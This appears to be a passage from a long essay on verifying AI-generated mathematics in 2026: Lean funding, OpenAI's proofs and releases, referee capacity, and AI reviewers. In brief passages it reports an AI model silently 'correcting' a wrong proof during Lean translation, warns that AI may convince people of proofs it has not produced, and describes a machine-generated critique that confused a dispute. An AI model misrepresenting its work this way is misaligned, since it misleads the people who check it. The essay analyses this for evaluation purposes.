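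De Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO in July 2023. De Moura is its chief architect and sits on its board, but he is employed by Amazon Web Services and, according to the Simons Foundation's *Leonardo de Moura*, works on Lean in his spare time. In 2024 the board also included Jeremy Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon University, and the Lean FRO listed Amazon and Google staff among its advisers.

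Philanthropists paid for much of the early work. The funders include the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Simons Foundation International and Alex Gerko, who founded the trading firm XTX Markets. In July 2025 Gerko gave $5 million to the Lean FRO and $5 million to Mathlib, as Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* announced. The Mathlib gift set up the Mathlib Initiative and helps pay five of the library's maintainers.

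AI companies have since joined the donors. Harmonic announced a $300,000 donation in February 2026, in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*. That July, Amazon announced the largest gift in the organisation's history. It did not disclose the amount, which was presumably more than Gerko's $5 million. Amazon sells AI services and is a major investor in Anthropic. The Lean FRO's published history includes no gift from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, though it is not presented as a complete list of donors.

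In its announcement, Amazon says it pays an outside organisation to develop Lean, which its own products depend on, because people find it easier to trust a proof when they can examine the tools behind it. It argues that customers, auditors and regulators can inspect software that a community governs in the open. This is a reasonable argument, but the organisation is not fully separate from Amazon, since the chief architect works for the largest donor.

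A donor would find it hard to buy a false verdict, because anyone can rerun a proof. Donors also have good reason to want bugs found, since a company that sells Lean-checked results would suffer if customers stopped trusting Lean. OpenAI's help with the bug hunt suggests as much, although donors might prefer that bugs get less publicity. In July 2026 the Lean FRO publicly described its failure within days. Donors have more influence over what the developers work on. A company that wants its AI to prove theorems faster may care less about making definitions easier for mathematicians to read, and the Lean FRO's small staff means it has to choose between such projects.

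### A warning against speed

In October 2026 seven prominent Lean users published *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), a warning about the rush to formalise mathematics with AI. They support the goal of formalising nearly all mathematics and expect AI to do much of the work, but they object to doing it as fast as possible. In September Jared Lichtman had launched a project to translate all known mathematics into formal code, and had asked people to imagine a trillion lines of it.

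Few people seriously doubted the theorems in question, so the value of formalising them lies in what others can do with the code afterwards. Avigad and colleagues doubt that Anthropic's Fermat proof will have much use, and Buzzard is continuing his own project to formalise a more modern proof. Avigad and colleagues also report that after Math Inc. used AI to finish another group's formalisation of sphere packing in eight dimensions, the original group tried to clean up the AI's code, found this more trouble than it was worth, and started again, still with plenty of help from AI.

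Avigad and colleagues also argue that a lousy formalisation of existing results can do lasting harm, making it "worse than no formalization at all". A large, unreadable library might discourage researchers from building a better one, since the theorems would officially count as formalised, and a costly failure could make it hard to raise money for a second attempt.

That warning seems too strong for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true. Ugly code that compiles is still good evidence if the formal statement matches the theorem, and Claude's 13 million lines make Fermat's Last Theorem slightly more certain. The warning is more convincing when the code contains new definitions, because later projects will build on them and a mistake could spread far before anybody noticed.

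Six of the seven are Mathlib maintainers, so they have a stake in the kind of careful, reviewed library they recommend. They also have direct experience reviewing code that other people rely on.

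## Two OpenAI results of 2026: one accepted at once, one disputed

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI models had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and mathematicians quickly accepted the result. On 1 August the company released ten more results, and within a day a critic claimed that one was wrong. Only the August results came with proofs in Lean, but OpenAI's own records list that code as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI systems had reviewed it. Nine outside mathematicians had seen the May proof before the announcement.

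### Erdős's unit distance conjecture

Suppose you draw nine dots on a sheet of paper and want as many pairs as possible to be exactly an inch apart. A straight line of dots gives eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked for the largest number of such pairs possible with n dots.

With many dots, a finer grid gives more pairs an inch apart. If neighbouring dots are a fifth of an inch apart, a dot far from the edge has 12 others exactly an inch away instead of four, because 3² + 4² = 5² and so going three steps across and four steps up also ends exactly an inch away. Erdős chose the spacing to produce as many of these coincidences as possible, which gave him about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The c/log log n term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement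 could do substantially better, and later offered $500 for a proof or a disproof.

The model found arrangements of n dots with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for infinitely many values of n and a fixed δ above zero. OpenAI (2026) reports that Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, has shown that δ can be 0.014. The improvement is tiny in practice, since the guaranteed number of pairs per dot doubles only when the number of dots grows by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹. But Erdős's conjecture ruled out any fixed δ above zero.

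Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with larger number systems, whose members form a lattice in a space of many dimensions. It used systems containing many numbers u that have size 1 in every coordinate. For any lattice point x, the points x and x + u are exactly 1 apart when the lattice is projected onto a plane, so a system with many such numbers gives many unit distances.

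Someone generalising Erdős's grid would naturally pick one number system and take more and more of its points. Sawin explains that this gives Erdős's old answer whichever system they pick, so they would see no reason to go on. The model instead took points from a region of fixed size and let the number of dimensions grow. This required an infinite sequence of suitable number systems, which number theorists already knew how to construct.

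### Who checked the May proof

According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI verified the proof. OpenAI then privately contacted outside mathematicians, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Nine of them published a shorter version of the proof, with individual comments, on the day of the announcement in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many people it had approached or whether anyone had declined.

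Nine mathematicians verified the argument, and they had more than a day to do it. Kallel and El Louadi, who compare this case with the August results, mistakenly credit five mathematicians with verifying it within a day. OpenAI had given the model the problem about two weeks before the announcement, and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto describes spending a weekend on possible improvements after he had checked the proof. The public saw the proof accepted at once partly because OpenAI had waited for the mathematicians' verdict before announcing it.

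Litt writes that Sellke and Sawhney asked him because he knew the relevant number theory. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, first heard of the result on a video call with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI. The nine wrote their comments without the company's direct involvement. They read a proof that the model had produced in one go and people had then made more readable with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, along with an edited version of the model's reasoning. They did not see the model's original output. Editing does not make a correct proof wrong, but it means outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of how much the model did by itself.

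The nine list research grants from public bodies and foundations but none from OpenAI. Neither their paper nor the announcement says whether the company paid them for their time or asked them to keep the result secret.

Alon and colleagues did not all check the proof. Gowers writes in their paper that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess it in detail, but that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. So he was relying on the number theorists for its correctness, much as an outsider would.

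The number theorists read the proof and simplified it. Sawin found that it needs only one well-chosen prime number instead of the many the model used, and the group replaced another part of the construction with a simpler one. Jacob Tsimerman, also at Toronto, had once looked for a counterexample himself and considered number systems of growing dimension, but found the idea too daunting to pursue. People who rework a proof as this group did have a good chance of noticing if it fails. But they worked together, like the Kepler referees, so their verdicts are not independent. The proof was also short, and Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks people might have been less willing to check the details if it had been a bit longer.

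### What a company-chosen reviewer's approval is worth

Anthropic used outside reviewers in a similar way that August, when a research version of Claude improved a result about the Riemann zeta function. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the function's important zeros lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. In its post, Anthropic says two of its own mathematicians validated the paper, and thanks two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, for examining it "on short notice". The post includes no quotes or conclusions from either of them.

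Claude's proof combines work by Goldston and his co-authors with work by other mathematicians. Goldston was therefore unusually well placed to notice if Claude had misused his theorems, though he also gains a little if they turn out to be more powerful than anyone thought. Claude and an Anthropic employee had also produced a Lean proof, so the case for the result does not depend much on either expert. Outside experts can still judge how important a result is, which a Lean proof does not show. James Maynard, a number theorist, told Scientific American that even an optimist would see no way to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself with these methods. Anthropic had said much the same in its post.

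A company that chooses its own reviewers can also choose which of their opinions to publish. Suppose it shows a wrong proof to 30 specialists, each with a 30% chance of missing the error. About nine would approve the proof, and if the company published only their opinions, readers would not know about the other 21. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this. It would be hard to do in mathematics, because any of the 21 could point to the faulty step, and the nine would probably change their minds. This would work only if the 21 kept quiet, so whether reviewers have promised secrecy may matter more than whether the company has paid them.

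OpenAI also had a recent reason to be careful. In October 2025 its vice president for science, Kevin Weil, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had found existing answers online (Olson, 2025, *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*). Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, called these claims "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem*. Bloom was one of the nine in May, and his approval carries extra weight because he had already criticised the company in public.

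The nine also signed their comments, unlike anonymous referees, and some of the comments were critical. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard warned that readers see this success but not all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She expects it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one. She also pointed out that the model's paper did not cite closely related work. In its announcement, OpenAI quotes Bloom's "moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof teaches us something new, but leaves out his next paragraph, where he says that some people in the field may be disappointed by how little they learn from it.

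So the approval of company-chosen reviewers seems to be good evidence that a short proof is correct, provided they are competent, sign their names and can speak freely. It is weaker evidence about the result's importance or the AI's reliability, because the company decides which successes the reviewers see. Kallel and El Louadi want companies to report how many problems their AI attempted and how many it failed to solve, which would help readers judge its reliability.

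Anyone who distrusts OpenAI's choice of reviewers for the unit distance result now has other evidence. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean proof that assumes only two older theorems, whose statements the team checked by hand against the published sources. Another system, Aleph Prover, produced a Lean proof of about 33,000 lines that rests on the same two theorems. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no internet access, arrived at the same central idea in a 22-page draft. The draft is weaker evidence than the Lean proofs, but it reduces the chance that the idea is an error specific to one company's model.

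### The August results and Connes's conjecture

The ten August results cover subjects from sphere packing to quantum information. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000. People wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result.

The fourth result is a counterexample to a conjecture that Alain Connes made in the early 1980s. Mathematicians can build an object from any group, called its von Neumann algebra, which keeps only some of the information about the group. For example, the four pairs of binary digits 00, 01, 10 and 11 form one group if you add them without carrying, so that 01 + 01 = 00, and a different group if you carry, so that 01 + 01 = 10. Both groups have the same von Neumann algebra.

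Connes conjectured that this cannot happen if a group meets two conditions. The first is property (T), a strong form of rigidity. The second is the infinite conjugacy class condition, which requires every element except the one that changes nothing to have infinitely many conjugates. A conjugate of an element x is what you get by undoing some element g, then doing x, then doing g.

OpenAI's model used the carrying trick on a much larger scale. It attached a rigid group H to an infinite commutative group, where addition is done without carrying in one version and with carrying in the other. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, explains that the algebra depends on how H moves the points of a certain space, not on how those points add. The two versions therefore have the same algebra. But the groups are different, because only the version with carrying contains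 an element that you have to repeat four times to get back to the start.

In Kallel and El Louadi's account, a critique appeared within a day, claiming that the groups do not meet the infinite conjugacy class condition. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it publicly, and others found an apparent error in the critic's group theory. The institution named in the critique seemed to exist only as a website, and the text looked machine-generated. Someone then published an investigation of the document's revision history. Some participants settled the matter for themselves by asking language models which side was right. Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi still considered the dispute unresolved.

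Kallel and El Louadi's description of the Lean code suggests that the critic was wrong. They report that the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. The kernel would therefore have rejected the proof if the groups did not meet the condition. They leave it to a human auditor to decide whether the lemmas about this condition apply to the groups in question, but the kernel already checks this. The critic may still have found a weak passage in the written argument.

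A cautious reader might want to rerun the Lean proof, because OpenAI's code specifies Lean 4.32.0, which is older than the July 2026 kernel repairs. OpenAI also set up the code so that a second kernel can check it.

The refutation of the conjecture no longer depends on OpenAI's proof. Shuoxing Zhou found a separate counterexample with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a draft by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou keeps the commutative group and H the same and changes only how H acts. Lean checked parts of the argument, Zhou checked and rewrote it, and another mathematician read the manuscript carefully. Both counterexamples came from OpenAI models and use the same general principle, so they are not fully independent. But the principle is standard, and specialists can read Zhou's proof in the ordinary way.

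Zhou's paper confirms that the conjecture is false, but not everything OpenAI claimed. It gives one pair of groups, while OpenAI gives an infinite family that all share one algebra. According to MathWorld, an online reference work, this family also answers a question that the mathematician Sorin Popa asked in 2013. The evidence for the infinite family is still mainly OpenAI's own proof.

### What was left for people to read

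Kallel and El Louadi measured how much of the August code a person would have to read to judge whether the formal statements are faithful. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, about 0.26% of the total. The statement of the Connes result is 223 lines long. OpenAI had put the statements in separate files to make them easy to find.

The files are short but not easy to read, because they contain 218 definitions written for this release. Every file imports Mathlib, but the model often wrote its own definitions of the main concepts. The Connes statement has 22 of these, including definitions of property (T) and the von Neumann algebra. A statement about the difficulty of a problem used in cryptography has 40, including a definition of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The statement that some group cannot be approximated by finite arrangements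 needs only three.

Kallel and El Louadi give an example of what a reader should look for. The model's definition of property (T) only considers spaces up to a certain size, while the usual definition has no such limit. The restriction appears to be harmless, because the groups in Connes's conjecture are countable, and for countable groups it is enough to consider spaces well within the limit. A specialist could check this in a few minutes, but most other people would not know whether the restriction was a mistake that weakened the theorem.

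Kallel and El Louadi argue that the May result was accepted because specialists had read it, and that the August one was disputed because none had. This is probably part of the explanation, but two cases are weak evidence, as they acknowledge. The label "agent-reviewed" reflects only what OpenAI recorded, and does not prove that nobody at the company read the statements. The other nine August results also had no recorded human reviewer, yet Kallel and El Louadi describe no comparable dispute about any of them. The ease with which anyone can now produce a technical critique that looks serious may have contributed as much to the Connes dispute as the lack of a specialist reader.

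### The audit of the ten results

In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 reports on the ten results and found that no confirmed substantive error remained in any main result. Some reviewers checked only particular constants or lemmas. Only one report covers the Connes result, and it is favourable.

An early report mistakenly said that a formula in the proof about quantum games had a condition the wrong way round. The formula used a bar over a letter to show the probability of failing. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the letter stood for the probability of succeeding instead. The reviewers' objection was valid only for this altered formula.

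The audit's main reservation is about the proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which concerns the size of certain convex shapes. One of the two reviewers asked for major revision because several steps were too compressed to check, though neither found an error. The Lean proof should settle whether the theorem is true, if it states the theorem correctly, but readers may still be unable to follow the written argument.

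Later research supports some of the results better than any report could. Song proved a much stronger version of the cryptography result, which implies the original if the proof is correct and the definitions match. Fournier-Facio, and separately Kun and Thom, used OpenAI's method to construct new groups that finite arrangements cannot approximate. They had to understand the method to do this, so they had a good chance of noticing if it did not work.

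The audit is less independent than its title suggests. The withdrawn objection was the Sienickis' own, so they were partly reviewing their own project. The project's rules also allow reports in which AI did most of the analysis, if a named person checks it and takes responsibility. The audit is useful evidence that people looked for errors and found none, but the reports are not 18 independent verifications. For most of the ten results, the Lean proofs and the later research are stronger evidence.

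### Can a program certify what a statement means?

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that formal verification cannot guarantee that a computer will behave as intended. A proof can show that a program matches its specification because both are formal objects, but it cannot show the same for a physical machine, which is not a formal object.

Kallel and El Louadi apply the argument to mathematics. Suppose you want a program to certify that a formal statement of Connes's conjecture means what Connes meant. The program needs a second formal statement to compare it with, and somebody has to write that one. The program can then prove the two equivalent, but you still have to ask whether the second means what Connes meant, and a third would raise the same question. Eventually someone has to read a formal statement and judge that it is right, and Kallel and El Louadi conclude that this has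 to be a human.

The first part of the argument seems correct in showing that nobody can prove a statement is faithful, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Even a human specialist's opinion is only evidence, and its strength depends on how often the specialist is right and how independent they are of the people who wrote the statement. An AI system that can read both English and Lean can supply the same kind of evidence, so it matters how good its judgement is.

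AI readers are most useful when they report a fault, because a person can then check the fault directly. For example, an AI reader could point out that the careless definition of "prime", which counts every odd number, makes 9 a prime, and anyone could confirm this in Lean. An AI reader could test the Connes statement in the same way. The whole numbers under addition do not have property (T), so if someone could prove in Lean that they meet the model's definition, the definition would be wrong. A definition that passes many such tests could still be wrong, but in fewer ways.

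An AI reader's report is harder to interpret when it finds no faults. Researchers could measure how often the reader misses faults by planting errors in statements known to be faithful and counting how many it catches. They could repeat this thousands of times, which nobody could ask of a human referee. But planted errors might be easier to find than real ones. An AI reader may also misunderstand a definition in the same way as the model that wrote it, especially if both come from the same company. Reviews by models from several companies would help, as would a specialist's review of any definition that is hard to test.

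People asked language models for a verdict on the Connes dispute. They would have learned more by asking for a specific element with only finitely many conjugates, which a group theorist could have checked.

### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

A paper can be wrong even when the Lean version states its result faithfully and the Lean proof is valid. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. It published both a written proof and a Lean proof. Scientific American reported that the Lean certification all but guaranteed that the result was correct.

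Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the two proofs and found that they do not match. They illustrate the problem with a much simpler theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave an AI model a wrong proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The model wrote a correct proof using the right factors. Anyone who saw only that the code compiled might have thought that Lean had verified the original proof.

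One mismatch between the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code is in Lemma 8.6, which limits how large the solution of a certain equation can be. The limit depends on the derivatives of the equation's input, which measure how rapidly the input varies. To control a given number of derivatives of the solution, the paper uses four more derivatives of the input, while the Lean code uses five, so the Lean version of the lemma is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code prove different limits on an effect of the fluid's pressure, using different arguments, and neither version can easily replace the other.

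Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. The mismatches therefore give no reason to doubt that the equations can blow up, but they mean that the Lean code cannot be taken as a check of each lemma in the paper. Hales's team was in the same position with the Kepler conjecture, but said openly that it had verified a different proof from the one the referees had read.

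Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it will ever stop. The result is about all possible texts, so an AI reader may still do well on ordinary papers, just as people can often tell that a particular program will stop. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about Lemma 8.6, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes. They had told it which lemma they were worried about, so this does not show that it would have found the mismatch without help.

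A mathematician who only wants to know whether the equations can blow up can rely on the Lean proof, once someone competent has read its statement. Anyone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in their own work has to either check the written argument for four derivatives or use five instead.

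## The October 2026 release of 722 papers: how much can referees read?

On 6 October 2026, two months after its ten August results, OpenAI released 722 papers on open problems from almost every area of mathematics. Twelve referees had spent four years checking a proof of the Kepler conjecture without finishing, so referees could not check all 722 papers soon. Mathematicians had to choose which papers to read, which left everyone else to decide how far to trust the rest.

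### What OpenAI released

The papers came from an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That is a success rate of about 9%. Leech and colleagues report OpenAI's claim that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) and solved special cases of another 27% (about 100).

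Kallel and El Louadi wanted companies to publish their failures as well as their successes, and here OpenAI at least gave the number of attempts. The mathematician Henry Wilton, who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), complained that the company had disclosed neither its failure rate nor how it selected the problems. He seems to be mistaken about the failure rate, but his complaint about selection matters more. OpenAI had reported a 45% success rate in an earlier announcement, and readers can learn little about the model from the fall to 9% unless they know how hard each set of problems was.

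Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* counts 377 results instead of 372. The difference probably comes from OpenAI's numbering. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists many of the groups under OpenAI's numbers, which go up to at least 376 but appear to skip some, such as 123 and 163. Using the highest number as the total would therefore give a slightly larger figure than counting the groups.

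### One wrong sign, three withdrawn papers

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two took from it. None of the three had Lean code. By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 other papers, and Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research at this level.

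The three withdrawals out of 722 count only the mistakes that people noticed in the first few days, when they had read very little, so the real error rate may be higher. The way the error spread matters more, because several papers in the release depend on others in it. One of these is about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether some algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. OpenAI's 62-page paper extends this result to fractions, but it relies on two other new papers that nobody had confirmed by 10 October. If each of the three papers had a 95% chance of being right, and their errors were unrelated, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%.

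Lean code protects some of the papers from this kind of mistake, though people disagree about how many. Leech and colleagues say 42% of the results have a complete Lean proof. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarising a report in The Verge, gives the same percentage, based on 300 main results among the 719 papers left after the withdrawals. In his November post on Xena, Buzzard says about 45% of the 722 papers came with "some Lean code", but then counts 290 theorems with code, which would be 40%. He adds that in about 38 of the 290 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, which leaves about 252. OpenAI has promised to keep adding code, which may explain some of the disagreement, but on any of these counts more than half of the papers had no Lean proof of their main theorem.

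One of Buzzard's 38 is paper 194, which claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement. He stresses that OpenAI never said the code proved the conjecture, and he suspects the company published before some of the formalisations were complete. A reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have thought the code proved the conjecture.

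### Who has read the papers?

The paper on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis seems to have the most expert readers. The important zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie in a vertical strip of the plane, between 0 and 1 on the horizontal axis. According to the Riemann hypothesis, they all lie on the line through the middle of that strip. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver at each edge that gets narrower higher up. OpenAI's 199-page paper proves that there are none to the right of 7/8. By symmetry, there are none to the left of 1/8 either, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip.

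Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. The result was also one of the easiest to trust without reading the proof, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check. The release also contains two different proofs of the theorem, though one company's model wrote both.

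Most of the other papers received much less attention in the first weeks. Wilton cares a lot about at least thirteen of the problems, most of them presumably in his own field of group theory. Two days after the release, he had not looked at any of the proofs in detail. He expected that checking and digesting them would take months, and from a glance he thought the write-ups varied wildly in quality. Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, was stunned that the solutions to two problems with little in common both used a technique he had relied on in his own work. Sauer is well placed to judge whether the model used the technique correctly, but his comment was a first reaction, and he did not say he had checked either proof.

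Five weeks after the release, Buzzard wrote that for many of the papers nobody had yet got round to the basic checks on the Lean code, such as comparing the formal statement with the written theorem. The code was public, and he had no reason to think any of the checks would fail.

### What referees do in practice

Journals might not have solved this problem even if OpenAI had sent them the papers, because refereeing checks less than most outsiders suppose. Compulsory refereeing is also fairly recent, as Fukui's history of it shows. The first learned journals appeared in 1665, and their editors alone decided what to print. The Royal Society in London began commissioning written reports in the 1830s, and its first two referees disagreed. In 1936 Albert Einstein withdrew a paper from *Physical Review* because the editor had shown it to an anonymous specialist without his permission. *Nature*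 has required referee reports for every paper only since 1973.

Greiffenhagen interviewed editors of leading mathematics journals about how they handle papers. The editors first ask for quick opinions on whether a result is important enough to publish. They send only the papers that pass this stage to a referee who checks for correctness, which is slow and doesn't guarantee that a paper is correct. The mathematician Melvyn Nathanson wrote in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* that many papers in refereed journals, and he thought most, are not really refereed, though this was his impression and not a measurement. Fukui cites a study by Grear, which found that published mathematics is not notably freer of error than other fields and that journals very rarely publish corrections.

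The quick opinions would not have helped much in October. They save referees' time because most submissions are not important enough for the journal, but OpenAI had chosen well-known open problems for its model. By OpenAI's count, the release solves 90 of the 500 problems that an AI ranked as the most important open problems in mathematics. An editor could not have dismissed many of those solutions as too minor to check.

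Refereeing can work very well. Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Repeated questions from Nick Katz, one of the referees, exposed a gap. Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it a year later, and their two papers filled an issue of the *Annals* in May 1995. Fukui points out that the circumstances were unusual, since the best possible experts were reading the most important result in decades under worldwide attention.

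Katz could also question the author. OpenAI named no authors on its papers, and a referee who got stuck on a step could not assume that anyone at the company understood it. The model might have been able to explain the step, but only OpenAI's staff could use it at the time. The company published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results.

### A backlog in numbers

Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year on an AI system that produces a new result for every $2,000, or 50 results a year. If the specialists who could check these results have 200 hours a year to spare between them, and each result takes 40 hours to check, they can check five a year and the backlog grows by 45.

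The $2,000 is above the estimate of $100 to $1,000 for each October result, but that estimate excludes failed attempts. OpenAI's model made almost eleven attempts for each problem it solved. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, each October result cost between about $1,100 and $11,000. The hours are more speculative and are meant to represent a narrow field whose few specialists also have to teach and do their own research.

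| Cost of a result | Specialists' time per result | Results produced in a year | Results checked | Growth of the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 40 hours | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| $2,000 | 20 hours | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| $2,000 | 4 hours | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| $1,000 | 4 hours | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The specialists can keep up with 50 results only if each takes them four hours or less to check. If the price of a result then halves, they fall behind again.

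Checking the 372 problems in the October release at 40 hours each would take about 15,000 hours, or around eight mathematicians working full-time for a year. The world has many more mathematicians than that, but very few of them can judge any particular paper. Wilton would need 13 weeks of full-time work to check thirteen problems at the same rate, which fits his own estimate of months.

A company could also pay for checking. At $100 an hour, 40 hours of a specialist's time costs $4,000, so a company with $100,000 could produce and check 16 results instead of producing 50 and leaving most of them unread. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes at which mathematicians will study major AI results. This would help, although the company would be paying the people who judge its work. The funding would not increase the number of specialists in a narrow field for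 at least several years.

### Can AI reviewers save the specialists' time?

Checking whether a theorem is true no longer takes a specialist many hours if the result has a complete Lean proof, so the argument's assumption that it always will is wrong. A number theorist who knows Lean can read the nine-line quasi-Riemann statement in minutes. A statement with dozens of new definitions, like some in the August release, takes longer, but still far less time than a 199-page proof.

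AI can also look for mistakes in proofs that have no Lean code. On 20 November 2026, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, claiming to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge released his own proof the same day, and Vakil made the draft public a year earlier than planned. Brian Conrad, whose notes on Mochizuki's theory came up earlier, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had written to report problems they had found with the help of different AI models. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises the episode.

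Eight hours is very fast for a 940-page draft. Reported problems can be misreadings or things the author can repair, and Conrad may already have noticed some of them. But a specialist can judge a reported problem without first reading the whole draft.

Suppose that 10 of the 50 results in the earlier example are wrong. An AI reviewer finds the mistakes in seven of them and raises false alarms about four correct results. If a specialist needs two hours to judge each objection, judging all 11 takes 22 of the 200 available hours. Once those seven wrong results are set aside, the specialists still have time to read only four of the remaining 43 papers in full, but about 7% of those 43 results are wrong, compared with 20% of the original 50. So AI reviewers can make unread papers considerably more trustworthy without much changing how many papers specialists read.

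One trial from early 2026 gives some reason for caution about how many mistakes referees miss. *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* (Harvey, 2026) describes a test called First Proof, in which eleven mathematicians, including a Fields medallist, gave AI systems a week to solve ten unpublished problems from their own research. Because the mathematicians chose the problems, OpenAI could not pick ones that suited its model. They also had their own solutions already, so they were unusually well prepared to check its attempts.

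OpenAI tried all ten problems. It acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published that February, that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. It used ChatGPT to help verify the attempts. After hearing from experts, OpenAI thought at least five were likely to be correct, but accepted that one it had been confident about was wrong. Several others were still under review, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Neither its model nor ChatGPT had prevented OpenAI from trusting a wrong proof. Models improved greatly between February and November, so the trial probably understates what AI reviewers can now do. It also shows that even specialists who know the answer to a problem may need more than a few days to judge someone else's proof.

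### Making authors do the checking

A journal can reduce the load on its referees by asking authors to do more of the checking. In 2026, Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, sent a number theory journal a long paper on magic squares. A magic square is a grid of numbers in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. The paper claimed to solve a well-known open problem by proving that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers.

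The journal returned the paper without a full review. The reviewer explained that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a subtle mistake, that this paper was very unlikely to be an exception, and that few number theorists would agree to look for the mistake. The reviewer wrote that if Fukui believed the argument, the best course was to formalise it in Lean with AI's help and publish the code before submitting the paper anywhere.

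Fukui had never written any Lean, but spent the next few months formalizing the paper's proof in it. Fukui could not complete the last step. The paper had shown that certain expressions are not squares as polynomials, but the proof needed the stronger claim that they never take a square value. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but it equals 1, a square number, when t is 0. Fukui had to write down the missing claim separately in Lean, which made it obvious that the paper contained no proof of it, though Lean itself did not flag the mistake.

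The journal only had to send one short letter, while a specialist might have needed weeks to find the same gap. If journals made this a general rule, specialists would spend far less time on each submission, and authors without a university post would have a way to prove themselves. The rule would be much harder on people who cannot afford the AI systems or whose field needs definitions that Mathlib still lacks.

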